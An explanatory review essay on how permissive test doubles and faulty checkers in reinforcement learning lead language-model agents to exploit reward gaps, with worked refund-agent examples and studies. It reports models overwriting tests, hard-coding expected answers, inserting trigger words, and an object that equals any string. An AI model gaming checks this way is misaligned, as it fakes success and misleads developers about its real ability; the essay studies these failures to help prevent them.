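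A shortcut that never occurs in a rollout can't earn a reward, so training can't reinforce it directly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the strict form of this limit: in its mathematical model of training, a strategy that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice the limit depends on the size of the training run. If an exploit needs ten unusual calls in a row, each with a probability of one in 100, it would occur on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, more than any training run will make. An exploit that earns a partial reward after each call is easier to learn, because training can reinforce the first call before the agent has ever made the second.

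A model seems to find a gap sooner when training uses more rollouts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs, with over 19 million rollouts, in which two small language models learned to solve programming puzzles. The fault was in the checker, not in a double of a service. In some runs the model could overwrite the tests, and in others it could see a few example tests and write code that returned only their answers. The researchers noted the first update at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the fault. This point could come earlier when the model made more attempts at each puzzle, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

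However, the initial rate of exploits did not determine how quickly a policy reached the halfway point. One policy that exploited the fault more often at the start took longer to get there than one that rarely did, and even runs with identical settings differed. Finding a gap early is therefore not enough to make the exploit take over.

### When the shortcut pays

The next step is easiest to follow in numbers. The ones below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

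The agent that handles complaints about late parcels has two strategies. The shortcut is to issue a full refund without checking whether the parcel has arrived. It always earns a reward of 1 but would fail against the real service. The careful strategy is to look up the order and apply the rules. The agent gets this right 60 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. At the start, it uses the shortcut in 1 per cent of its rollouts and the careful strategy in the rest.

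Each update multiplies the probability of a strategy by $e^{0.1 \times \text{reward}}$ and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $x_t$ is the share of the shortcut after $t$ updates, then

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t\, e^{0.1}}{x_t\, e^{0.1} + (1-x_t)\, e^{0.06}}.$$

The ratio of shortcut to careful work thus grows by a factor of $e^{0.04}$, or about 4 per cent, with every update.

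| Updates | Share of the shortcut | Average measured reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.604 | 0.594 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.628 | 0.558 |
| 100 | 36% | 0.742 | 0.387 |
| 115 | 50% | 0.800 | 0.299 |
| 150 | 80% | 0.921 | 0.118 |
| 230 | 99% | 0.996 | 0.006 |

The measured reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward would think training was going well. For the first 50 updates, true success declines so little that the drop could be mistaken for noise. Between updates 50 and 150, the agent loses most of its ability to do the job.

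Now let careful work earn 1 as well, because the agent has learned to get every refund right. Both strategies grow by the same factor, so the shortcut stays at 1 per cent indefinitely. The double has the same gap as before, and the agent still hits it in one rollout out of a hundred, but training doesn't make this any more frequent. The harm is then like that of a permissive double in a test suite, which leaves an existing defect in place. **A gap becomes a target when it pays better than honest work.**

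The number of updates before the shortcut reaches a share of one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left((1-x_0)/x_0\right)}{0.1\,(r_s - r_c)},$$

where $x_0$ is its initial share and $r_s$ and $r_c$ are the average rewards for the shortcut and for careful work. If careful work earns only 0.2 because the tasks are hard, the shortcut needs about 57 updates. If careful work earns 0.9, it needs about 460, which is more than the 400 updates in the run above, although it would still have a share of 36 per cent when that run ended.

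If a better checker gives the shortcut a reward of 0, the shortcut's share falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 40,000 after 100 updates, even though the double is still permissive.

Careful work can also earn less reward than the shortcut even when it always succeeds, because it takes longer. In three of the four Maco-RL environments, a rollout that used up its allowance of time, steps or text earned only 80 per cent of its normal reward. Under such a rule, an agent that handled every refund correctly but used up its allowance half the time would average 0.9, while one that refunded everybody immediately would earn 1.

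GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, depends on difficulty in a similar way. If one of eight attempts earns a reward by using the shortcut and the other seven fail, the shortcut gets an advantage of about 2.6. Its advantage is only about 0.4 if six of the other seven succeed, and zero if all seven do. A single exploit therefore moves the policy about seven times as much on a task that the agent otherwise never solves as on one that it nearly always solves.

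Some findings fit this account, although none comes from a double of an outside service. Roth and colleagues made three games harder, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and most models exploited the planted flaws more often as difficulty increased. These models were already trained, so the result concerns how often an agent tries a shortcut, not how training reinforces it. Deng and colleagues did train their models, and found that exploits took over earlier when the puzzles ran from easy to hard than under many other orders. They suggest that when the hard puzzles are bunched at the end, correct solutions become too rare to compete with exploits the model has already discovered, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

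The Maco-RL runs provide a rough estimate of how much more often a shortcut can earn a reward than honest work. In the feature-development tasks, the environment sometimes contained leftover copies of the finished code that the agent could copy. In one early run, the agent copied code in 12 per cent of all rollouts on these tasks, but in 43 per cent of the rewarded ones, so a rollout with copied code was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. Honest work on these tasks seldom earned a reward. In an initial screening with a different model, 83 per cent of the tasks produced no success in eight attempts.

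Zhang and colleagues don't report whether copying became more common during the run, so these figures show that the agent had an incentive to copy, but not what effect the incentive had. The agent may also have copied more often on tasks where it would have succeeded anyway. The researchers removed the copies once they found them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) likewise warns that training can reinforce such behaviour and raise scores without improving the agent's work, but it too describes cases without measuring how much the behaviour grew.

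### The equation behind the example

The worked example is a special case of a process that biologists use to model natural selection. Rad and colleagues apply it to language models by grouping a model's possible answers to a problem into a small number of strategies, each with a probability $p_i$. Under the replicator equation,

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $\dot p_i$ is the rate at which the probability changes, $f_i$ is the strategy's fitness, meaning how well it pays, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of all strategies, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy that pays better than average grows and one that pays worse shrinks. The factor $p_i$ in front means that a strategy with a probability of zero never appears. In the example, the fitness of each strategy is 0.1 times its reward.

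To study faulty checkers, the researchers sort all strategies into correct and wrong ones. Their checker accepts a correct answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. One that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7. Since $J$ is also the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer, it determines which way training pushes the policy. For GRPO with two strategies, one correct and one wrong, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

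$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction:

- If $J > 0$, wrong answers die out.
- If $J = 0$, training has no direction and the policy drifts at most by chance.
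- If $J < 0$, wrong answers take over.

The crude refund double, which returns "ok" to every well-formed call, can produce the last two cases. Suppose a checker looks only for an "ok" in the transcript. When a customer is owed money, the checker gives the same reward whatever amount the agent refunds, so $J$ is zero and the agent learns nothing about amounts. When a customer is owed nothing, the agent should decline, but declining leaves no "ok" and earns 0, while an improper refund earns 1, so $J$ is −1, the worst possible value.

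Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. They reversed some of the checker's decisions at random and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
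| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. A checker that accepts all correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones still improves the model a little, while one with a slightly negative $J$ makes it collapse. The researchers note that their software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit, which could have lowered $J$ further and caused some of the collapse.

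At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. This may be because the equation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a larger standard deviation gives a weaker push towards correct answers. For a problem that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.44 if all the checker's errors are false positives and 0.19 if they are all false negatives.

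The theory also predicts that any positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy and that noise only slows learning, hence the paper's title. The 1,410 training updates were too few to confirm this, and the researchers leave the question open.

The GRPO equation also shows that the worked example overstates how quickly a rare shortcut spreads. The example multiplies each strategy's probability by an exponential of its reward, which corresponds to a method that penalises each update for moving too far from the current policy. A shortcut that starts out a hundred times rarer then needs only about 115 more updates to reach a probability of one half. In the GRPO equation, growth depends on the square of a rare strategy's probability, because the agent seldom tries the strategy and each success raises its probability only slightly. A shortcut that is a hundred times rarer would therefore need about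 a hundred times as many updates. If training follows this equation, many rare gaps will still be unexploited when the run ends. Neither formula accounts for the way real networks generalise from one task to another, so neither can reliably predict when a shortcut will take over.

Developers can limit how far a shortcut spreads by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. With this penalty in the equation, the share of wrong answers settles between 0 and 1 even when $J$ is negative. But the penalty doesn't correct a misleading reward, and wrong answers can still become very common if it is weak. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiment to isolate the effect of the rewards, and the Maco-RL runs also didn't use one.

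### A good average with one bad exception

The condition $J > 0$, which almost any checker meets, doesn't protect the refund agent in the worked example. Before training, 1,000 of its rollouts would include 396 honest failures, all of which the checker rejects, and 10 shortcuts, all of which it accepts. The checker therefore accepts 10 of 406 wrong rollouts, a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. If it also accepts all correct work, $J$ is 0.975, higher than in any of the noisy settings in the experiment. Yet after 230 updates, the agent succeeds in fewer than one rollout in a hundred.

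The agent's mistakes change during that time, although the checker stays the same. When the shortcut reaches half of all rollouts, the false-positive rate is 71 per cent and $J$ is 0.29. At the end, the rate is 99.6 per cent and $J$ is 0.004. $J$ stays positive throughout, so anyone relying on its sign would have expected the agent to improve.

The model of Rad and colleagues uses one false-positive rate for all wrong strategies, whereas the checker in this example always accepts one of them and never accepts the others. Their model also treats each strategy as either correct or wrong, whereas careful work here succeeds only some of the time. Using a single rate is misleading even without the second difference. If a checker rejects some correct answers but always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind earns more reward on average than correct work, however many other mistakes the checker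 catches. The replicator equation handles this case correctly as long as each strategy keeps its own fitness, and only averaging over all the wrong strategies hides the problem.

Their experiment used random noise, which an agent can't learn to exploit. If a checker wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad refunds by chance, the agent can't learn which ones will be accepted. A permissive double makes the same error every time, so an agent can learn to rely on it. Experiments with systematic errors are therefore closer to the case of a faulty double than experiments with random errors.

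Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the runs where the model could see a few example tests. Among the programs that passed only those examples, honest but incorrect attempts were fairly common early on, and programs that simply returned the expected answers were much rarer but eventually dominated training. This is probably because an incorrect program passes the examples only occasionally, while one that returns the expected answers passes every time. The researchers' simulator, fitted to the recorded runs, also ranked puzzles by how strongly an exploit on one encouraged exploits on others. The three highest-ranked puzzles all had rollouts with such shortcuts or fixed answers.

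A low overall error rate is thus weak evidence that a checker and its double are safe to train against. A developer also needs to know how often they accept each kind of wrong action, particularly the rare ones. Random sampling from the untrained policy is a poor way to find rare wrong actions. Verifier fuzzing, which deliberately feeds a checker many odd inputs, is better suited to finding them.

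### An early case: a video game inside a neural network

Researchers saw an agent exploit a flawed simulation well before anyone trained language models this way. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a scene from the video game Doom without letting it play the game during training. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the other side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

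The researchers first recorded 10,000 rounds played with random moves. From these, one neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. The second network then served as a double of the game, built from recordings instead of written rules. As in the 1998 aircraft experiment, they trained with an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. The algorithm tried many variants of a small controller and kept those that survived longest inside the second network.

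In early experiments, the agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. These moves don't work in the real game, so the simulation, which served as the double, reported survival where the real game would have reported death.

A setting called the temperature controlled how much randomness the network used in its predictions. The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested each agent in the real game.

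| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

The two agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulation did no better in the real game than an agent moving at random. The best agent in the real game had trained in a harder simulation, where it scored less than half as much. Too much randomness also hurt, because it made the simulation so difficult that the agent learned less.

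At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Nearly every way of moving earned the maximum score, so the agent didn't need to discover anything and had no reason to learn to dodge. This is like a refund service that never returns an error. The vanishing fireballs are the other kind of flaw, which only a particular behaviour triggers, and selection finds that behaviour.

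This agent's controller received the network's internal state as input, which an agent in a simulated shop would not. The researchers compare this to seeing the memory of the game engine. It let the agent find ways to manipulate the simulation more easily than it could have from the images alone, so the difference between the two columns is a poor guide to the difference to expect with other doubles.

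The explanation for the failure applies better to test doubles. The later version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), attributes the failure to states outside the network's training data. The recordings came from random play, and the trained agent reached states that random play rarely reaches. A double built from recorded calls to a refund service could have the same weakness. It may match the real service on 99 per cent of ordinary requests, but training can move the agent towards the unusual requests where the match is worst. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeating the whole procedure, using new recordings from the trained agent to improve the simulation each time.

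### A recent case: errors that still earned a reward

In the Maco-RL office tasks, an agent managed emails, calendars and scheduled jobs through tools, and a language model helped to grade the result. The software that read the agent's tool calls rejected any in the wrong format and returned a message explaining the correct one, but the grading was permissive and didn't penalise these failed calls enough. At update 93, one rollout earned the full reward of 1 although the software had rejected its calls 90 times in 144 turns. By update 95, every office rollout used for training contained rejected calls, which affected 94 per cent of the agent's turns. The rewards then collapsed.

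Zhang and colleagues needed three repairs:

| Restart from update | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Deduct 0.1 from the reward for each badly formatted call | Problems returned at update 146 |
| 130 | Also halve the text allowance and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 | Collapse at update 187 |
| 170 | Also end the rollout with a reward of 0 at the first badly formatted call | Stable up to update 270, where the record ends |

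An accurate error message did not help here, because the agent could ignore it and still earn the reward. For the same reason, a faithful double would not have been enough unless the grader took its refusals into account.

Unlike in the worked example, where the shortcut drives the measured reward towards 1, the reward here eventually fell, presumably because an agent whose calls nearly all fail can't complete enough tasks to satisfy even a lenient grader. Bad calls may have earned nothing themselves but spread because they appeared alongside useful work in well-rewarded rollouts. The researchers blame the lenient grading, but they made several changes one after another and never ran a controlled comparison. In a separate experiment, they also saw tool-call failures and a collapse in rewards when they trained on one kind of task at a time, which they attributed to unstable training. Instability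 may also have produced the first bad calls in the office tasks, and the lenient grading may have let them persist.

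## Do experiments show that faulty acceptance damages a policy?

The experiments that come closest to an answer alter the checker rather than a test double, because their tasks involve no outside service for a double to replace. Researchers train language models on sums or short programs, let the checker accept some wrong answers, and then measure how many problems the models can really solve.

A result of this kind applies to a permissive double if the double's wrong "ok" affects the reward. That happens when the checker uses only the refunds the double has recorded, but not when it gets the correct refund from another source. These experiments also can't show what an agent loses by never seeing an error message, because a model answering an arithmetic problem has no later step in which to react to one.

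### Experiments with faulty environments

A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one with a tool that refuses forbidden calls and one with a version that accepts them, and then try both on the real service. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found no training studies of checkers for tool-using agents, only audits.

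Several experiments come close to showing that faulty acceptance damages a policy. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared two policies trained on practice websites generated by a language model, one on the raw sites and the other on sites that had passed verification. The second policy did better on new sites. But only 48.6 per cent of the tasks on the raw sites had a working solution, so the main defect of those sites was that they blocked correct work, not that they accepted faulty work.

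In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), agents practised in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Early runs levelled off at a score of about 47 because the environment was silently corrupting data. After repairs, comparable runs reached 73 or 74. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from fewer wrong rejections and how much from fewer lost attempts, and they don't mention wrong acceptances. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fault resembling a silent no-op, in which the environment skipped a step and filled in the feedback. The researchers re-tested 1,060 finished policies on clean environments, but the tasks were control problems such as balancing a pendulum, and the main question was which checks detect a fault.

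*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) replaced the office software in the OfficeBench benchmark with a test double, a language model that made up the software's replies and also gave the rewards. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents trained in the simulation outperformed agents trained in the real environment, perhaps because the simulated replies were more consistent. This suggests that not every difference between a double and the real software is harmful. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permissiveness, and in at least one of the simulations the language model was told to return an error for badly formatted calls.

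The clearest evidence of damage comes from robotics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt a simulator of a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which showed a fall. In the simplest of the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes with proper physics. A simulator that omits falls is much like a refund service that never refuses a request. The missing falls may not be the only cause. In the simulation, the failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as a working policy did, so other predictions were probably wrong too.

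### Random and systematic errors

Checker experiments allow more control, and the most important thing they vary is whether the errors follow a pattern. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the simplest case, in which the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$, whatever the answer contains. If the index $J$ from the previous section, here $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, is positive, a developer who knows both rates can undo the damage on average by replacing each reward $\tilde r$ with

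$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts 20 per cent of wrong refunds and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. After the correction, an accepted refund counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. A wrong refund then averages $0.2 \times 1.14 - 0.8 \times 0.29$, which is zero apart from rounding, and a right one averages 1.

The correction doesn't help against the systematic errors of a permissive double. If the 20 per cent consists entirely of refunds on undelivered orders, which the double always accepts, an early refund gets a reward of 1.14 every time, while a correct one still averages 1.

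Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on an answer's content, in which case they treat their two rates as averages. They report that the corrections also worked under less regular noise. But Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested these corrections against a wrong acceptance that a policy can learn to trigger.

Real checkers make correlated errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions from a small language model and scored them with rule-based checkers. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Xin estimates that averaging over eight answers therefore reduced the errors only as much as averaging over about 1.7 independent answers would. Part of the correlation may reflect how hard each question was. Xin didn't train a policy on the rewards.

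### Sums with a corrupted checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in training. The task was arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers, so the researchers could track true success however faulty the reward was. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In each of 500 updates, the model attempted 64 new questions, four times per question.

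The researchers then corrupted the checker in one way at a time. Afterwards they tested each policy on 500 further questions.

| The checker's fault | Qwen, right on first attempt | OLMo, right on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
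| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. With a checker that rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13 points behind, and the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have closed that gap.

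Systematic rejections also caused little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected the formatting mark, they stopped using it. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, although more slowly. By analogy, an agent may be able to work around a refund double that wrongly rejects amounts with cents, if it has another way to complete the task.

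Systematic acceptances were much worse. With the checker that tolerated near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100 per cent by about update 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, so the advantages were all close to zero and learning stopped, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Accepting "Certainly" had a similar effect, since the model put the word at the start of working that was otherwise mostly correct.

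"Python" led to a collapse. The model began to write what looked like Python code and then made up the output, because it had no way to run the code. Even with 16 attempts at each question, the trained Qwen model solved only 4 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the untrained one. This collapse is much better evidence than a plateau that faulty acceptance can produce a defect, because the model lost an ability it already had. In a plateau, the faulty checker may only have failed to improve the model.

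The pattern held with three random seeds, two other training methods and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. It didn't hold for every starting model, so the effect of a fault depends on the policy as well as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss checker, while the two main models only plateaued.

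### Why one word stalls learning and another destroys it

"Certainly" and "python" are equally easy to write, and the checker rewarded both every time. The difference lies in the rest of the answer. To measure it, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$, such as a word or phrase:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would have under a perfect checker. A positive conditional advantage means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than the others in their group. Suppose one of four answers is right. The right answer has a true advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has a true advantage of about −0.58. The pattern's conditional advantage is about 0.58 if it occurs in the right answer and one wrong answer, and about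 −0.58 if it occurs only in wrong answers.

The researchers tested the idea on about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase they trained a separate policy with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the results illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
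|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive value belonged to useful steps in the working, so rewarding them led to a plateau. "Reason step by" had a negative value. It came from answers in which the model repeated its instructions, and after training the model did little except repeat them. "Let me verify" had an equally negative value but was less than half as common, and rewarding it did almost no harm.

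This last result differs from the worked example in the previous section, where a shortcut that began at 1 per cent took over. This is probably because careful work in that example never earned more than 0.6, whereas here the model soon learned to do the sums, so using a rare phrase could add little reward.

These results suggest that, for the refund agent, it matters which habits a gap rewards. A double that accepts any amount once the agent has looked up the order still rewards the lookup, which a good agent also does, so training might only stall. A double that accepts refunds before delivery rewards agents that don't look anything up. Collapse is more likely if the untrained agent often skips the lookup.

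### A smaller error with a worse result

A checker with a lower overall error rate can do more damage to a model. The near-miss checker accepted answers within a range on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues halved this range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo.

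A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Say the right answer is 100 and the model's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts everything from 90 to 110, a model that aims for 100 succeeds 95 per cent of the time and one that aims for 105 only 84 per cent, so the reward still favours the right answer. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 succeeds 48 per cent of the time and aiming for 105 succeeds 68 per cent. The model now does better by being wrong on purpose. (The example leaves out the extra reward for hitting 100 exactly.)

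Permissive doubles often err in only one direction. The refund service rejects amounts above what the customer paid, and a double without this rule errs only by accepting refunds that are too large. An agent training against that double would do best to request too much when it is unsure of the amount.

How consistently the checker errs also matters. When it rewarded "python" only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. One run began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 updates. At 50 per cent, the models didn't exploit the word at all. A double that follows fixed rules is therefore more dangerous, while a language model that simulates a service may do less damage if it accepts a bad call only occasionally.

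Some consistent errors are also hard to exploit. In another variant, the checker accepted any answer of a certain length. The models rarely hit the required length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30 per cent, and the errors only delayed learning.

### Adding a correct checker

Developers may be able to use a correct checker, or the real service, for part of a training run. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between the faulty checker and a correct one. For the faults that had caused a plateau, using the correct checker in one update out of ten was largely enough, and the models came close to normal performance after a delay. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct checker in every second update.

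In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so its updates no longer changed the models much. Nearly all the useful learning after that came from updates with the correct checker.

A refund agent may not be able to use this solution. A model can write "Certainly" and still get the sum right, but an agent can't refund an undelivered parcel and also handle the complaint correctly. The faulty updates would continue to favour the early refund while the correct ones discouraged it. The result would depend on how often developers used each checker and how large the reward for the refund was, and the arithmetic experiment doesn't show what ratio would be enough.

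### Weak tests that did little harm

Nobody would deliberately build a checker that accepts any answer containing "python", but ordinary test suites also accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined what happens when a model trains against such a suite, and its results are the main evidence against the strong claim.

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the exercises, using the original tests to reward one and the extra tests alone to reward the other. Each version trained for 400 updates with five random seeds. Zhang then scored both on 292 new exercises using extra tests. This is close to the missing comparison between a permissive and a strict double, though it uses test suites instead of doubles.

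Zhang separates confirmatory results, for which the analysis was fixed before the data existed, from exploratory ones. In the main confirmatory result, the version with the extra tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead on the new exercises. The upper bound on the gap, at 95 per cent confidence, was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of rewards that went to false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, did not trend upward during training.

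A second confirmatory test addressed the objection that 400 updates might be too few. Zhang trained two other models, one from DeepSeek with 1.3 billion parameters and one from Meta with 1 billion, for 800 updates with three seeds each. Neither model met the criterion for growth. The test was sensitive enough for this to be meaningful for the DeepSeek model, but for the Meta model it would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63 per cent of the time.

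In the exploratory results, the version trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward without a matching gain on new exercises, so its training score was misleading. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives and classed 47.57 per cent as wrong code. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 36 to 61 per cent, because the cases cluster in a few exercises. The other cases included acceptable code that failed a faulty extra test and programs that ran out of time. The share classed as wrong code began at 69 per cent and fell as Zhang excluded more doubtful cases.

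Most of the same wrong outputs also appeared in samples from the untrained models. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones.

One exploratory result suggested local harm. On 47 of the new exercises whose original tests were weak, the version with the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher. But a few exercises accounted for most of this difference, and the DeepSeek model showed the reverse.

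Scoring with extra tests should favour the version that trained on such tests, which makes the small gap more striking. But neither version learned much, and a policy that hardly changes can't suffer much damage. Both versions improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and by less than 2 on the rest, so a gap of 0.75 points would be about a third of the total improvement. Zhang also reports that language models wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper, and that two early checks on the method for identifying wrong programs failed. The main comparison uses only test results, so it doesn't depend on that method.

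### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies can be reconciled by an inference from their designs, though neither study tested it. The maximum reward in both was 1, so no single wrong answer could receive more than a right one. But "python" received that reward every time, while an honest attempt at a sum initially succeeded about one time in five. On the MBPP exercises, a wrong program received a reward only if it happened to pass the tests.

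Right and wrong programs that passed in the same group received the same advantage, so training favoured wrong programs only in groups where every rewarded program was a false positive. These made up 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with any reward, depending on the model.

The arithmetic models also needed to learn only one habit. "Python" worked on all 32,000 questions, so every success made the same behaviour more likely on the next question. The gaps in the MBPP tests differed between exercises. A program that sorts a list in the wrong order may pass one weak test, but learning to write it doesn't help with an exercise about dates.

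Model size probably explains less. Egashira and colleagues saw a collapse in a model of 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly larger than Zhang's, and the near-miss checker's false-positive rate peaked within about 50 updates. A larger model might still do more harm on MBPP, because it could find one method that exploits hundreds of separate gaps in the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 used such a method, an object that counts as equal to any string.

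A refund double can resemble either case. If it returns "ok" to every well-formed call, the agent can satisfy a naive checker the same way on every complaint, as with "python". If it lacks only the voucher rule, the gap affects a few tasks and the agent has little to gain by learning to exploit it.

### Results with other checkers

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. They borrow the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their agreement isn't entirely independent. But some of the studies they review use checkers that nobody had deliberately corrupted.

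One language-model judge accepted empty introductory phrases. After a policy was trained against it, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third case, a policy could overwrite the program that scored it. It learned to do so in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. In each case, one behaviour could earn reward on every task, which fits the reconciliation.

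Models don't always learn to exploit faulty acceptance. When eight models could overwrite their tests, only two learned to do it through reinforcement learning alone. Random errors aren't always harmless, either. A Qwen model lost less than 4 points on a mathematics benchmark when researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30 per cent.

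Gupta and Joshi write that Zhang found no effect on accuracy, but Zhang's result shows only that any effect is at most 0.75 points. They are more cautious about the field as a whole. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central findings each rest on a single run.

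## What does an agent fail to learn when a tool never returns an error?

A refund agent often still has work to do after a call fails. A permissive double never returns an error, so the agent gets no practice at that work, even if the checker never rewards a wrong refund. The agent can learn to refund the right amount and still respond badly the first time the live shop rejects a call.

### What a refusal would teach

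A real refund service can turn down a request for many reasons, and they call for different responses:

| Reply from the service | If the agent repeats the call | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | It works after a pause | Wait, then repeat the call |
| Timeout | The customer may get two refunds | Check whether the first refund went through |
| Amount exceeds payment | The service refuses again | Look up the order and correct the amount |
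| Order not delivered | The service refuses until the parcel arrives | Explain this to the customer and stop |
| Service replaced by a new one | It fails again | Switch to the new service |

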